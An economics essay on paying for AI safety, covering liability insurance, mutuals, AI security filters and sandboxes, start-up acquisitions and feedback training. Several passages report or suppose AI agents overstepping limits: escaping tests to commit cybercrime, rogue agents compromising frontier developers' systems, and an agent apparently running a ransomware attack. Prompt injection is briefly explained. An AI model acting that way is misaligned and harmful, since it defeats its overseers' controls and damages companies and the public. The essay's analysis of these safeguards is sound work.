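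Insurance can do the most good where a company's incentives are worst. Suppose a company could cause a $100 million accident. Ideal care would hold the yearly chance to 1%, but a race with rivals has pushed it to 2%. Buying insurance makes the company a little more careless, which raises the chance to 2.5%. The insurer's inspections and conditions then bring it down to 1.5%, so insurance has lowered the expected harm by $500,000 a year. If the company had already been at 1%, the insurer could only have undone the carelessness its own policy caused.

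Trout thinks insurers have little room to improve safety when the victims would be the company's own customers, because those customers can take their business elsewhere. He sees much more room when a rare disaster would hit outsiders. His AI example is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made the pollution worse, while cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills or leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced it.

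Insurers work harder to reduce risk under one large policy than under many small ones with the same total exposure. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers reduce risk better than general ones. To do this well, insurers also need stable law and claims that arrive soon after the conduct that caused them. With asbestos, workers sued decades after they had breathed the dust, so insurers could not have raised premiums in time to penalize careless employers.

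Clear liability matters even more. An insurer that covers lawsuits can cut its costs by making accidents rarer or by making claims harder to prove. Strict liability makes the second method less useful because victims don't have to prove carelessness. Trout's favourite example is workers' compensation. US states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent in safety engineers. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though other changes in industry must have helped.

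Trout's reasoning implies that AIUC's current business is in the less promising part of the market. A company that buys a voice agent will notice when it misinforms callers, and can switch to another vendor. Trout writes that where insurance for such failures already has buyers and sellers, it is much harder to argue that the market has failed. AIUC may still help good vendors prove their quality, and earn well from it, while improving safety only modestly.

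He sees much more room for insurers to reduce risk at the largest developers, mainly because of competition, research that benefits rivals, a reputation the whole industry shares, and overconfident founders. In the 2025 paper, he finds little evidence that these companies would be unable to pay for the harm they might do, which limits what an insurer's money can add. He puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, and a developer worth several hundred billion already has more than that to lose. Insurers would instead have to contribute inspections, standards and a steadier view of rare risks.

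### Boilers, cars, reactors and computer networks

Steam boilers often exploded in nineteenth-century factories and ships. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections, so its engineers could find weak boilers before they burst. Boiler owners had good reason to want the inspections, because an explosion could destroy their own factory. The company still exists as HSB, and Munich Re bought it for $742 million in 2009. Selling inspections and insurance together was evidently good business, but Munich Re's price was for the whole insurance company, so it can't be used to calculate the return on preventing explosions.

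Car insurers contributed mainly by providing information. In 1959 groups representing about 80% of the US car insurance market set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century, but better roads, seat belts and emergency medicine contributed too, and nobody has isolated the insurers' share.

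Insurance has also affected how carefully individuals drive. Trout cites strong evidence that buying car insurance makes drivers less careful. But he also cites a study of drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer.

Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit, but they probably kept little of the financial benefit of its work. Safer cars cut claims for every insurer, and competition then lowers premiums, so most of the saving passes to drivers. An insurer can profit for a while if it foresees the fall in claims and its prices come down more slowly than claims do.

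Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a risk that insurers were reluctant to cover. In the 1950s no insurer would cover a reactor accident without limit, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance and committed the government to covering larger losses. Private insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on its findings.

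ANI did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a point Trout concedes to sceptics. After the accident, operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that they jointly own. NEIL insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. According to Trout, INPO once got a plant owner's top executives removed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

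Serious incidents at US plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, and each plant produces more electricity. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but he also thinks INPO works partly because a strict regulator backs it. NEIL is an inexact model for AI because it covers the operators' own losses, such as damage to a plant. ANI, which belongs to investor-owned insurers, covers harm to the public, the kind of harm that matters most in an AI catastrophe.

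The profits also went to different places. Trout reports that nuclear insurance is profitable, and ANI has a monopoly on some compulsory cover. NEIL is a mutual and returns its surplus to its members, so whatever it saved by making plants safer went to the plants' owners, who also sold the extra electricity.

The evidence from cyber insurance is the least encouraging. In 2025, law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff used it to argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. Cyber insurers set premiums mostly from simple facts such as a customer's size and industry, which are poor indicators of its defences. Schwarcz and Wolff also found that after a breach, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case these were used as evidence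 of negligence. This could save the insurer money in court and leave the customer open to the same attack.

Trout accepts that this happened but thinks cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and insurers broadly agree on requiring some controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. Leung and colleagues mention Shauhin Talesh's research, which describes cyber insurers as unofficial regulators because their conditions for cover become standards. But a later study by Talesh and Bryan Cunningham found that new data and technology had changed insurers' behaviour very little.

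Cyber insurance has been profitable, but that is poor evidence that insurers make their customers safer, because an insurer can profit just by choosing its customers well.

### Why one insurer holds back and a mutual may not

Suppose ten insurers share a market equally, and one of them could spend $5 million on a new way of testing agents that would cut everyone's claims by a total of $20 million in the next year. Its own claims would fall by only $2 million, so it would lose $3 million on the research. The other nine would save $18 million in total and could use the savings to undercut it. If a single insurer covered the whole market, the same research would leave it $15 million better off until its premiums fell.

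Fire insurance worked the same way in eighteenth-century Philadelphia. A brick house protects its neighbours, but its owner isn't paid for that. An insurer that covers most of the street gains whenever a fire doesn't spread. Trout also cites research on housing insurance in Switzerland as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

An insurer with a monopoly can have a reason to discourage safety improvements if the law makes companies pay only for harm caused by negligence. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore keep its claims low by keeping industry standards low, and research that raised those standards would expose customers that were slow to meet them to liability. Trout sees this as another reason for strict liability.

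Mutuals avoid part of the problem because the customers own the insurer and keep what it saves. Members also know one another's business and can apply peer pressure at little expense. Many of the largest US law firms insure themselves this way, though they are rivals, and shipowners' mutuals cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier AI developers that would enforce standards, review incidents and share the cost of safety research.

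A mutual could also raise the maximum that developers would pay for safety. In the earlier example, work that halved the yearly risk of a $50 billion disaster earned its seller $7.5 million a year, because the developer had only $10 billion to lose. If five such developers had to cover one another's unpaid damages, the group could lose $50 billion. The same work would be worth five times as much to the group, and the seller might earn $37.5 million a year. The seller would earn no more than that if the disaster cost $5 trillion, because the group would still have only $50 billion to lose.

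Developers have not yet formed a mutual. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to push them to do so by making the whole industry liable for damage that a bankrupt member couldn't pay for. This would give each company a reason to monitor the others and the group a reason to insure itself. Trout doubts that this would be enough, because Congress tried something similar with nuclear power. From 1975, every operator had to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after it happened. The operators formed no effective mutual or safety body until after the Three Mile Island accident.

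A successful mutual would leave little for outside investors because it is a non-profit. If AIUC or a similar company ran the audits, its only buyer would be the mutual, which the developers own and which could bargain hard over the fee. A mutual may be the best arrangement for safety, but it is among the least profitable for the companies that propose it.

### Who should have to buy cover

Trout and Weil both want to make insurance compulsory for AI developers. Weil's model is car insurance, which nearly every US state requires. Insurers pay for the harm drivers do to others, so they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to rate cars accurately, and Weil expects an AI developer's insurer to want equally accurate information. Trout agrees about the incentive but thinks a badly designed mandate would waste it.

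| | The mandate Trout rejects | The mandate Trout supports |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many harms, most of them small | Named catastrophes only |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for risks such as biological weapons or failing infrastructure |
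| Self-insurance through a captive | Allowed | Barred |
| Likely insurers | Several competing firms | One mutual or one compulsory pool |

Under the first version, insurers would sell small policies, wait for claims to come in, and spend little on understanding the risk before then. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, so nobody independent would examine them. Under the second, one insurer would have billions at stake on a handful of customers, so it could not wait for claims before studying the risk. Trout would have the government encourage the developers to form a mutual by promising not to treat it as a cartel. If they refused, the government could push insurers into a joint pool, which would charge more.

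Car insurers see so many crashes that a wrong rating soon shows up in claims, but a frontier AI developer's insurer might go years without a catastrophic claim. Weil's mandate would therefore work best for frequent harms, unless it included something like Trout's high coverage limits and ban on captive insurers.

Insurers told Trout that catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of the limit each year, and that they would probably not offer much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120–200 million a year, far more than the $8.4 million assumed earlier for a licensed verifier. However, most of that money would build up reserves, and only part would pay for safety work.

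### Risks that insurers cannot price

The main objection to any mandate is that insurers don't know how to price frontier AI. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that an insurer could tell a careful developer from a careless one, particularly since developers have most of the expertise. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* argues that the problem is more basic, because the threats are too new and poorly understood for anyone to assign them probabilities. It calls the start-ups in this market "piddling in size relative to the task".

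Trout replies that a crude price still does some good. If premiums rise with the scale of a developer's operations, deploying models more widely costs more, which slows the race even if the insurer can't judge the developer's precautions. The insurer can also require particular safeguards without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk. This is plausible, but a price based on scale doesn't reward safety work, so it creates no customers for the companies that sell it.

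Trout also argues that insurers have handled new dangers better than expected. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per reactor per year, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, those rates mean one incident every four years and one every 200 years, respectively. Trout says the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude. But this is a single success, and serious accidents are too rare to test such estimates closely. Insurers were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, and for the long shutdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic.

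Trout concludes from these cases that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought about and badly with those they haven't. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes an existing remedy for terrorism, in which the US Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario each year and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. An AI version would not produce a reliable probability, but it could expose policies that would all pay out at once. Artzt and deVadoss describe how this could happen in *Agentic AI and the law*. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig reported that an AI agent had apparently carried out an entire ransomware attack through a known weakness that many companies share. Someone could cheaply repeat such an attack against thousands of them.

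The other objection is the size of the worst losses. Trout cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, about 8,000 times what a $2 billion policy would pay. Trout and colleagues suggest combining a mutual insurer with catastrophe bonds and a rule that spreads unpaid damages across the industry. Investors who buy a catastrophe bond hand over money in advance, earn interest on it, and lose it if the disaster happens. A developer that raised $1 billion this way at 5 percentage points above the safe interest rate would pay $50 million a year for the protection. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that the bonds would also push developers to adopt stricter safety standards. Bond prices could do this only if investors could tell safe developers from dangerous ones, which insurers also struggle to do.

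Trout's more basic reply is that catastrophe cover is valuable mainly because it gives insurers a reason to prevent catastrophes. He thinks that once several billion dollars are at stake, a larger sum would not make anyone much more careful. That seems reasonable for precautions that stop a disaster from starting, but it fails for containment that makes a disaster smaller. Like a judgment-proof developer, an insurer with a $2 billion limit would pay the same amount whether the damage was $50 billion or $5 trillion, so it would have no financial reason to demand that a developer isolate its systems.

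## Selling safety tools and containment as a service

Many companies pay for isolation, filters and monitoring even where insurers do not demand isolation, because they want to use chatbots and agents without losing money or data to them. Vendors charge for these tools by usage, much as they do for other business software, so a customer's bill depends on how heavily it uses AI and only loosely on how much harm the tools prevent.

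### What vendors sell

A retailer whose AI agent answers customers and issues refunds can buy protection of several kinds.

| Product | What it does for the retailer | Usual unit of price |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on inputs and outputs | Reads each message before the agent does and each reply before the customer does, and blocks the harmful ones | Calls, or amount of text |
| Automated testing | Sends the agent thousands of hostile requests before release and after each change, and records which ones succeed | Test runs, or a yearly subscription |
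| Agent monitoring | Logs each refund, login and file the agent touches, and alerts staff or stops the action if it breaks a rule | Seats (users), devices or agents |
| Isolated environment, or sandbox | Runs the agent's code on a sealed-off machine that cannot reach the rest of the network | Hours or seconds of computing |

Filters are often small AI models. One of their main uses is to catch prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

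Large vendors sell these tools together. Prisma AIRS, a suite from the security company Palo Alto Networks, checks the models customers download, looks for badly configured systems, runs automated test attacks, filters live traffic and controls agents. Palo Alto Networks' *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the three months to October 2025 lists subscriptions that customers buy per user, per device or by capacity. The company sells mainly to distributors, who sell to resellers, who sell to customers, so distributors and resellers also earn a margin.

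### Why the price follows usage

Suppose two companies each send 100 million messages a year through the same filter, which costs $0.50 per thousand messages, so each pays $50,000 a year. The first runs a recipe chatbot, and the filter saves it $100,000 a year in refunds and complaints. The second runs an agent that orders materials for laboratories, and the filter lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in ten thousand. The filter's social value, V, is $100,000 a year at the first company and $10 million at the second. The vendor captures 50% of V from the first and 0.5% from the second.

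A vendor of safety filters can't easily charge a laboratory supplier more than the usual rate, because a rival with a similar filter would offer that rate. Competition pushes the rate towards the cost of checking a message, which is the same for an order of chemicals as for a recipe. The vendor also can't charge for the disasters its filter prevents, because it has no way to count them.

A vendor that sells a safety filter could charge for each message it blocks, but that would reward it for blocking harmless ones. If it charges for each message it checks, the customer can save money by checking fewer. A company that sends a random tenth of its messages to the filter cuts its bill by 90%, but an attacker who tries once has a 90% chance of avoiding the check.

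Sandboxes are also priced by usage, not by the harm they prevent. At $0.10 an hour, 10,000 hours in an isolated environment cost $1,000, whether the agent inside is sorting invoices or practising cyberattacks. If better isolation cut the chance of a $5 million escape during cyberattack practice by one percentage point, it would be worth $50,000 for that work and almost nothing for sorting invoices. A vendor could charge extra for a stronger sandbox, and some customers would pay, but the extra charge would still depend on the hours they used.

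Usage is a rough guide to exposure, since an agent that does more work has more chances to go wrong. On Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (1 September 2026), chief executive Nikesh Arora said that agents' traffic through one of the company's network products had grown ninefold in nine months. He called the growth in traffic, data and machine identities a long-term benefit for every part of the business. The company benefits from this growth even if most of the new traffic is harmless.

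Contracts reported on the same call suggest that spending on security only weakly follows danger. A payments company committed a high seven-figure sum, probably between $5 million and $10 million, to Prisma AIRS. Arora also reported several seven-figure orders for network security from a group of buyers that includes governments, new cloud companies and frontier AI developers. The products differ, and he did not say which orders came from developers. But the sums are of the same order of magnitude, even though a failure at a frontier developer could do far more damage than one at a payments company.

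Arora used the summer's escapes as a selling point, telling investors that rogue agents had compromised systems at several frontier developers and that one got out because nobody had properly restricted its access. The product he was promoting, Idira, gives each agent its own identity and limited permissions. The developers' failures may therefore have helped Palo Alto sell access controls to banks and telecoms companies. Those sales would make the customers safer but would not change the developers' own test environments.

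### What the market forecasts count

In August 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that companies would spend almost $4.8 billion on securing AI in 2027, up 68.7% from $2.8 billion in 2026. It expects almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The total covers four named products:

- **AI application security**, which protects the AI applications a company builds, at $851 million in 2027.
- **AI usage control**, which limits what employees and agents do with AI tools, at $749 million.
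- **AI governance platforms**, the compliance software described earlier, at $462 million.
- **AI gateways**, checkpoints through which a company routes its AI traffic, at $429 million.

Those four add up to about $2.5 billion. The remaining $2.3 billion, nearly half of the market, is in a category called "Other Securing AI" that Gartner's announcement does not break down.

The governance figures show how uncertain such forecasts are. In February, Gartner forecast that companies would spend $492 million on AI governance platforms in 2026. In August, it forecast $275 million for the same year, and even its forecast for 2027 was below $492 million. Gartner may have changed its definition, or demand may have been weaker than expected.

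Dell'Oro Group's *AI Systems Security Market to Rise from Zero to Nearly $8 B* (2026) forecasts that a narrower market, security for AI models, applications and agents, will grow from almost nothing to nearly $8 billion by 2030. This market includes testing and live filters, and nearly 60 vendors already compete in it. If they shared $8 billion equally, each would have about $133 million in revenue. That would be a good business, but a small one compared with Palo Alto's newer security products, which alone bring in $9.1 billion a year.

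Dell'Oro bases its forecast on the nearly $400 billion that it expects companies to spend on AI systems in 2030. Security would then take about 2% of spending, well below the 5–10% that Hobbhahn borrowed from IT security. The $276 billion that Juniper forecast for AI assurance in the same year would equal more than two-thirds of Dell'Oro's base. Juniper's definition is broader, and some of the spending it counts would come from governments and AI developers, but definitions alone probably don't explain a gap this wide.

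Gartner's numbers lead to a similar conclusion. The market they cover would have to grow 36-fold in the two years after 2028 to reach $276 billion. At the 61% annual growth implied for 2028, it would reach about $20 billion in 2030.

### Teece on who profits from an innovation

A market can grow quickly without rewarding the companies that invented its products. The standard explanation comes from *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece's revision of his 1986 paper on why companies that make breakthroughs so often lose to followers.

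One of his examples is the CAT scanner, which combines X-ray images into a picture of the inside of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British company better known for records, and EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973. The machine was complicated, so hospitals needed training, support and repairs, which EMI was poorly equipped to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had service staff. They could also study EMI's scanner and copy its main features. GE began taking orders in 1976, and by 1978 EMI had lost the lead. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, the year the scanner business collapsed and another company rescued EMI. GE later bought what remained of the business.

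US rules on hospital spending also shrank the market in 1977, so copying was not EMI's only problem. But GE faced the same rules and still did better than EMI.

Teece explains such cases by asking how easily rivals can copy an innovation and who owns the complementary assets, his term for the other things needed to sell it. These include factories, distribution, repair services and a trusted name. Some are generic, meaning many suppliers offer them and an innovator can rent them cheaply. Others are specialised, meaning few companies have them and a newcomer would need years to build its own.

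If patents or secrecy protect the innovation well, the innovator has time to build or rent the assets it lacks. If rivals can copy it, the profit tends to go to whoever controls the specialised assets. Teece adds that established firms could take all of the profit if they completely control those assets and copying is easy.

Distribution matters less while companies are still experimenting with designs, because no one knows which design customers will want. Once the market settles on one, companies compete on price and scale, and the owners of specialised assets gain the advantage. AI security may be near that point. Arora said that most of Palo Alto's largest Prisma AIRS deals now include several modules, which suggests that big customers prefer a suite to separate tools.

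Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, wrote that protection is often quite weak for digital businesses, and that a company with open-source AI software has to profit from something else, such as large amounts of good data. He also found that the pioneers of "enabling technologies", which many industries can build on, typically keep only a "tiny fraction" of the value. This counts against the strong form of the claim, that the most widely useful safety method should earn the most. A method that made every AI agent more reliable would create enormous value in hospitals, banks and factories, but its inventor would have trouble charging all of them.

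Teece thinks private companies will underinvest in such technologies without government support.

### Free filters and bundled safeguards

The basic design of a prompt-injection filter is easy to copy because researchers publish both attacks and defences. To sell one, a start-up also needs a place in the customer's flow of messages, recent data on attacks, and approval from the customer's security staff. Cloud providers and large security companies already have all three.

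Large AI and cloud companies can charge little or nothing for safety tools. Meta gives away Llama Guard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Microsoft gives away PyRIT, a toolkit for automated attacks on AI systems. OpenAI offers companies that build on its models a free service that flags harmful text. Microsoft's cloud applies content filters by default to many of the models it hosts, and Amazon sells filters within its own AI service.

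A free tool limits what a vendor can charge for a better one. Suppose a retailer would lose $1 million a year to attacks on its chatbot if it had no filter. A free filter stops 80% of those losses and costs $20,000 a year to run. A vendor's filter stops 95%, so its social value is $950,000 a year compared with no filter. But the retailer will pay at most $170,000 a year for it, which is the extra $150,000 of prevented losses plus the $20,000 saved by not running the free one. If the free filter improves to 90%, the most the vendor can charge falls to $70,000, even though its own filter hasn't changed.

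Releasing safety tools for free improves safety, because companies that would never have bought a filter can now use one. It also helps the companies that release the tools, which earn their money from models and computing. If a chatbot leaks customers' data, the retailer will switch it off and stop paying for the model behind it. In Teece's terms, the filter makes the provider's other products more valuable, so the provider can profit from the filter without selling it.

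Agent controls are following the same pattern. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer tools for managing agents, and that more than 40 start-ups in the field have gone through Y Combinator.

Bundling cannot easily remove the advantage of independent vendors, because a company that uses models from three developers may want one tool that covers all of them and may not trust a developer to judge its own model. Arora expects companies to use a growing variety of models, including open-weight ones that they run and retrain themselves. That prediction is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in it because Palo Alto doesn't depend on any one model. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has to add its own safeguards, but it can choose a free filter rather than buy one.

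Gartner thinks established vendors will probably keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, because these build on systems for managing data and software that customers already have. Start-ups are entering application security and usage control, which together account for $1.6 billion of Gartner's forecast for 2027. Gartner expects larger security companies to buy many of them.

### Who bought the start-ups

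Many such purchases have already happened. In most of them the buyer already had a large group of customers for a related product.

| Start-up | Main product | Buyer | Year announced | What the buyer already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Model testing and filters | Cisco | 2024 | Network equipment and security |
| Protect AI | Model scanning, testing and monitoring | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 | Firewalls and security suites |
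| Prompt Security | Controls on employees' use of AI | SentinelOne | 2025 | Protection for computers and servers |
| Lakera | Filters against prompt injection | Check Point | 2025 | Firewalls |
| CalypsoAI | Testing and filters | F5 | 2025 | Systems that manage application traffic |
| Pangea | Filters and access controls for AI applications | CrowdStrike | 2025 | Protection for computers and servers |
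| Koi | Security for software and AI tools on employees' computers | Palo Alto Networks | 2026 | Firewalls and security suites |
| Promptfoo | Open-source testing tool | OpenAI | 2026 | AI models |

Few of these buyers announced a price, and the start-ups seldom published their revenue. The best-documented deal is Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI, for $700 million according to the investment research firm Zacks. Protect AI had raised about $108 million from investors, so its founders and backers made a large profit.

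The rest of the deal's history fits Teece's account. Zacks reported that Prisma AIRS had a "pipeline" of possible sales worth at least $10 million within weeks of its launch. Palo Alto completed the purchase in July, according to RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025), and finished building Protect AI's technology into the suite only in October. So Palo Alto's salespeople had found interested customers before the start-up's technology was fully part of the product.

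By the summer of 2026, Palo Alto's Prisma AIRS had more than 800 customers and over $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions. It reached that level within four quarters of going on general sale, faster than any of the company's earlier products. The average customer pays about $125,000 a year.

It isn't yet clear whether the buyer or the sellers got the better deal. Palo Alto's operating profit was 12.5% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2025. At that margin, Palo Alto would need 56 years to earn back $700 million from $100 million of annual revenue, but less than six if Prisma AIRS grew to $1 billion a year. Some of the revenue would have come without Protect AI, since Palo Alto already had its own products.

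Protect AI's owners did much better than EMI's because they sold while several large security companies wanted the same kind of product. Competition among buyers lets a start-up bargain for part of what its technology will earn through the buyer's sales network, but its position weakens as each large company makes its purchase. With nearly 60 vendors and perhaps a dozen likely buyers, the later sellers may have to accept much less.

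Palo Alto's other purchases suggest how much distribution is worth. CyberArk, which manages logins and permissions, was a large, established company when Palo Alto bought it. CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings* reports that Palo Alto had 75,000 customers and nearly ten times as many core salespeople as CyberArk. In the quarter to July 2026, the two sales forces together sold CyberArk's products, now called Idira, to more than 200 Palo Alto customers that had not bought them before. Koi's product went from about 40 customers to more than 100 within months of joining the suite. Both figures come from Palo Alto's presentation to investors, and Koi might have grown quickly by itself in a booming market. Still, a start-up with a few salespeople would struggle to reach 200 large companies in three months.

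None of these prices depended directly on the harm a product prevented. Buyers value a start-up by what it can sell, so a tool that stops employees from pasting confidential files into a chatbot can be worth more to them than one that only a few frontier developers need.

### Independent vendors with lasting revenue

The best counterexample to Teece's account comes from cloud security, the market that Dell'Oro tracks alongside AI systems security. Customers spend nearly $4 billion a year on tools that find weaknesses in software running on cloud services, about ten times as much as five years earlier. Wiz, a start-up founded in 2020, had the largest share of revenue in 2025, even though Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the clouds and know what runs on them. Microsoft came second, followed by CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, neither of which runs a major cloud.

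Wiz succeeded partly because its product worked across rival clouds, and no single cloud provider had much reason to build such a product. Independent AI security vendors hope to have the same advantage with rival models. Google bought Wiz for $32 billion, completing the purchase in 2026, so Wiz's founders and investors captured a great deal of value, and a cloud provider now owns the market leader.

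CrowdStrike and Palo Alto are better evidence that a security company can stay independent. Palo Alto had $21.2 billion of contracted future revenue in July 2026, and its largest customers renewed and expanded their subscriptions by more than 20% over the year. Both companies took more than a decade to reach this position, and they now own complementary assets that smaller vendors lack.

Vendors that sell only AI controls have newer revenue. Mintive, founded by two former Google engineers, has raised $11 million and gained more than 50 customers since it launched its product in February, according to Inc. Russia. Its software controls which services an agent may use, records what the agent does, and caps how much a company's agents can spend on calls to AI models. Some customers may care more about the cap than the records, since an agent left running can produce a large bill overnight. The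 cap makes the product easier to sell, and customers become somewhat safer as a result. But Mintive's income from customers who buy the product mainly for the cap is weak evidence of how much they value safety.

Demand for monitoring should last, because few companies do it well. Inc. Russia cites research by Delinea, which sells access controls, in which only 19% of companies could tell in real time that an agent had exceeded its permissions. Of those that had experienced this, 55% took at least a day to notice. Delinea benefits from alarming results, so these numbers probably overstate the problem, but they are consistent with what happened at OpenAI, whose staff saw an alert and let the test continue. A vendor could sell such alerts for years even if they don't prevent incidents.

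### Harbor's attempt to charge for risk

Vendors of safety tools usually lose little when the tools fail, because they typically cap their liability at a year's fees. The San Francisco start-up Harbor combines a safety tool with insurance that pays out when the tool fails.

Harbor came out of stealth in October 2026 with $10 million from investors, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). Its customers are mainly banks, insurers and other regulated companies. Co-founder Jesús Santos described how Harbor works in Exame's *Startup capta US$ 10 milhões para monitorar agentes de IA* (2026).

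1. **Inventory.** Harbor lists every AI agent that a company runs, with the model, tools, data and permissions that each one uses.
2. **Measurement.** It selects the relevant risks from a list of 45 and estimates how often each failure happens and what it costs, using tests and the agent's past decisions.
3. **Control.** Its software checks each action before the agent carries it out. Santos gives the example of a bank that requires a person to approve refunds above $5,000. If the agent tries to refund $7,200, the software stops the payment and sends the case to an employee, along with the reason.
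4. **Insurance.** A policy covers the losses that get through. Harbor measures the agent again whenever its model, tools or data change, and adjusts the price.

Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor as putting "its own money behind whatever risk is left". But Santos told Exame that Harbor sets the price and decides which customers to accept, while partner insurers supply the capital and bear the losses. Santos's account is more plausible, since a single large claim could use up Harbor's $10 million. Harbor is therefore closer to the underwriting agents described earlier than to an insurer, though its controls also run inside the customer's systems.

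The combination could bring the price of a safety tool closer to the value of the risk it removes. Suppose a bank's agents would cause $1 million of losses a year without controls, and Harbor's software prevents 80% of them. If loading is 40% of the premium, insurance would cost $1.67 million without the controls and $333,000 with them. The bank can compare the two quotes and see that the software lowers its premium by $1.33 million, without relying on Harbor's estimate of the software's value. If Harbor charged $400,000 for the software, it would capture half of the $800,000 in losses prevented.

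Few sellers of safety tools can show a customer such a number. In the earlier formula, the insurer's quote raises c, the part of the improvement that the buyer believes, because a third party will lose money if the estimate is wrong.

Like other underwriting agents, though, Harbor probably earns less commission as its customers become safer. At 15% of each premium, it would receive $50,000 a year with the controls instead of $250,000 without them. It would gain from making its customers' agents safer only if the software fee exceeded the $200,000 difference. Harbor has not published its prices, so outsiders can't tell which part of the business matters more. It also has not disclosed its insurers or policy limits. Santos said Harbor was in talks with three of the five largest banks in Latin America, but he didn't confirm how many paying customers it had there.

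Harbor also sells the controls it measures, which gives it a reason to overstate their effect. As with AIUC's audits, the insurers can correct this if claims are frequent. Claims should be frequent here, because a bank's agent makes thousands of decisions a day about refunds, credit and debt collection, and a wrong one usually shows up in the accounts.

Other start-ups sell similar combinations. According to its Y Combinator launch page, Mount scans a company's agents and tests them with attacks before selling the company liability cover. Klaimee prices insurance by an agent's risk score and promises evaluation, certification and cover in less than 24 hours. That speed will appeal to a small vendor that needs a certificate to close a sale, but a day leaves little time to find a rare fault.

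Competition will probably reduce what any of them can keep. If insurers learn that blocking unapproved refunds cuts claims by 80%, they can offer the same discount to a bank that uses Microsoft's controls or its own. The bank would still get the $1.33 million saving, and the price of the software would fall towards the cost of running it. Harbor's best defence would be data on how thousands of agents fail, which would be harder for rivals to copy than a refund rule. But insurers will collect the same claims, and a large cloud provider can observe far more agents than Harbor can.

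## What AI developers earn from their own safety work

A developer can build safety into the model it already sells and recover the cost through the model's price, while Harbor and other vendors have to persuade customers to pay for safety separately. Training on human feedback, probably the most lucrative safety technique so far, reached customers built into models.

### How a safety technique made chatbots saleable

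GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was powerful but awkward to use. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word of internet text, so a user who typed a question might get back a list of similar questions. It also made up facts and sometimes produced abusive text. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had shown in 2017 that an AI system could learn a goal from people's judgements of its behaviour when nobody could write the goal down.

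*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers used these rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjusted GPT-3 until the second model scored its answers highly.

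People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The final stage of feedback training used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for companies building on its models in January 2022. On 30 November it launched ChatGPT, which it had trained with similar feedback methods. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, and OpenAI had 800 million weekly users by December 2025, according to *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025). Feedback training doesn't explain all of this growth, since ChatGPT was also free and easy to try.

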